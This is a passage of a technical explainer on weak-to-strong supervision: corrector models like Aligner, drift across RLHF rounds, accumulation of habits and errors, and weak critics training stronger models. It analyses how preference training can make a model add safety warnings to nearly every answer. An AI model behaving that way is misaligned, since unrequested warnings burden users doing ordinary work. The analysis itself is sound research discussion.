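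Part of the explanation may be that preference pairs don't show how often a correction is needed. Suppose the corrector adds a safety warning to 10% of answers and never removes one. SFT teaches the base model to write a warning about 10% of the time. In the preference pairs, however, whenever only one answer has a warning, that answer is the preferred one. A reward model trained on these pairs can learn to always reward warnings, and the base model may then add them to nearly every answer. The penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits this.

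Independent evidence supports preferring SFT when the teacher is unreliable. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) uses a supervisor's comparisons to improve the training data instead of optimising the model against them. If the supervisor prefers the model's new answer to the existing training answer, the new one replaces it. The model then trains from scratch on the revised data. This method did better than DPO with both simulated supervisors and people working under time pressure.

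### Three rounds of training

Developers often repeat RLHF or DPO several times. Ji and colleagues warn that the preference data may come from answers unlike those the model now produces. A reward model trained on such data can score the current answers incorrectly, and each round builds on the errors of the last. Training may end up favouring longer answers whether or not they are safe.

A corrector can supply fresh preference pairs in every round by revising the current base model's drafts, so at least one answer in each pair is typical of that model. The Aligner paper compares this method with the usual procedure over three rounds on Alpaca2-7B, using the three successive sets of preference data in PKU-SafeRLHF. The usual procedure applied RLHF and DPO to each set directly. The other method trained a new Aligner on each set, used it to correct the base model's answers, and trained the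 base model on the resulting pairs. The paper reports that this method raised helpfulness in every round and also improved safety, whereas the usual procedure raised helpfulness but left the answers unsafe.

The experiment doesn't show that a corrector can keep improving a model without new human judgements, because each round's Aligner learned from new ones. The comparison also depends on how the team used the preference data. PKU-SafeRLHF labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and training on the helpfulness labels alone would probably produce helpful but unsafe answers with or without drift.

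The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that RLHF and DPO on corrected answers made Alpaca-7B much less helpful. Having the model write its own drafts can't fully explain the difference, because Alpaca-7B did that too. The correctors also differed, and those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF may have made less cautious corrections.

Results are less encouraging when the corrector stays the same. Ji and colleagues treat correction followed by SFT as one round of iterated distillation and amplification, in which a helper improves a model's answers and the model then learns to produce the improved answers unaided. They report that harmlessness rose while helpfulness fell. When the corrector revised the trained models' answers, the judge rated 81% to 97% of comparisons as ties, depending on the model, question set and quality being judged, so after one round the same corrector made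 few further improvements that the judge could detect.

### How habits and errors build up

A corrector can go on changing the wording after it has stopped improving the answers. Aligner, for example, may tend to add the phrase "important to". In nine examples from the early version of its paper, three of the drafts and six of the corrections tell the user that something is "important to" do, note or remember. The authors chose these examples, so the counts give only a rough idea of how common the phrase is.

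With the corrector running separately, each answer passes through it once, so it adds a habit only once. Training the corrections back into the base model can make the habit accumulate. Let p be the share of the base model's answers that have the habit, u the share of the other answers to which the corrector adds it, and v the share from which the corrector removes it. If the base model learns the corrections perfectly, the share after one round is

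p(1 − v) + (1 − p)u.

In the earlier example of warnings, u is 10% and v is zero. If no answers have warnings at the start, 10% have one after the first round, 19% after the second and 27% after the third. If the rounds continue, the share approaches u / (u + v), which is 100% here. If the corrector also removed 10% of existing warnings each round, the share would approach 50%.

Factual errors accumulate the same way. With the repair and spoiling rates used earlier (30% and 4%), a base model that starts at 95% accuracy would fall to 92.7%, 91.2% and 90.2% over three rounds. A real base model might do better, because it won't necessarily learn bad labels that conflict with its earlier training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well a strong model can perform when trained on a weak model's labels, and concludes that training on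 them too long leads to overfitting. Stopping training early should therefore help.

Checking each correction before it enters the training data should help more. For instance, people or a reliable scorer could compare it with the draft. A developer can also add data from outside the loop, as in *Escaping Collapse* (2025), where a model trains repeatedly on its own answers and those of a weak outside source. In one version of the experiment, half of the outside answers are wrong.

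### Using the weak model as a critic

The weak model can comment on the draft and leave the changes to the strong model, so that its own wording can't enter the training data directly. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* with a 3.8B critic and a 14B model, both from the Phi-4 family. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, they counted a question as solved if any of 16 answers was right.

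| Method | IFEval | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model alone | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| With a critique of each draft | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| With deliberately bad critiques | 88.0% | 83.3% |

With bad critiques, almost four-fifths of the gain on IFEval remained, so most of that gain may come from giving the model a second attempt. The gain on the science questions disappeared.

Jin and colleagues train the benefit into the strong model by using it as its own teacher. The model predicts each token of its draft twice, once with the critique in its prompt and once without. Training moves the probabilities without the critique towards those with it by minimising the KL divergence between them, so the model learns to respond as if it had read the critique. Each round uses new drafts and critiques. The method keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct,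 so it needs an answer key or an automatic check in addition to weak supervision.

Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. A separate experiment used a 1.7B critic and a 4B strong model. Accuracy on 121 science questions kept out of training rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% after ten, even though every round used fresh critiques with the misleading ones filtered out.

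Two other methods use weak models differently. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a strong model learns from a weaker model's complete chains of reasoning, so the labels contain none of the strong model's own work. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) instead uses the weak model's mistakes. It mixes the two models' token scores and trains the mixture to predict the correct token. The mixing makes wrong tokens harder for the strong model to reject when the weak model scores them highly. The method avoids imitating the weak model, but it requires correct answers to train on, which a corrector is supposed to supply.
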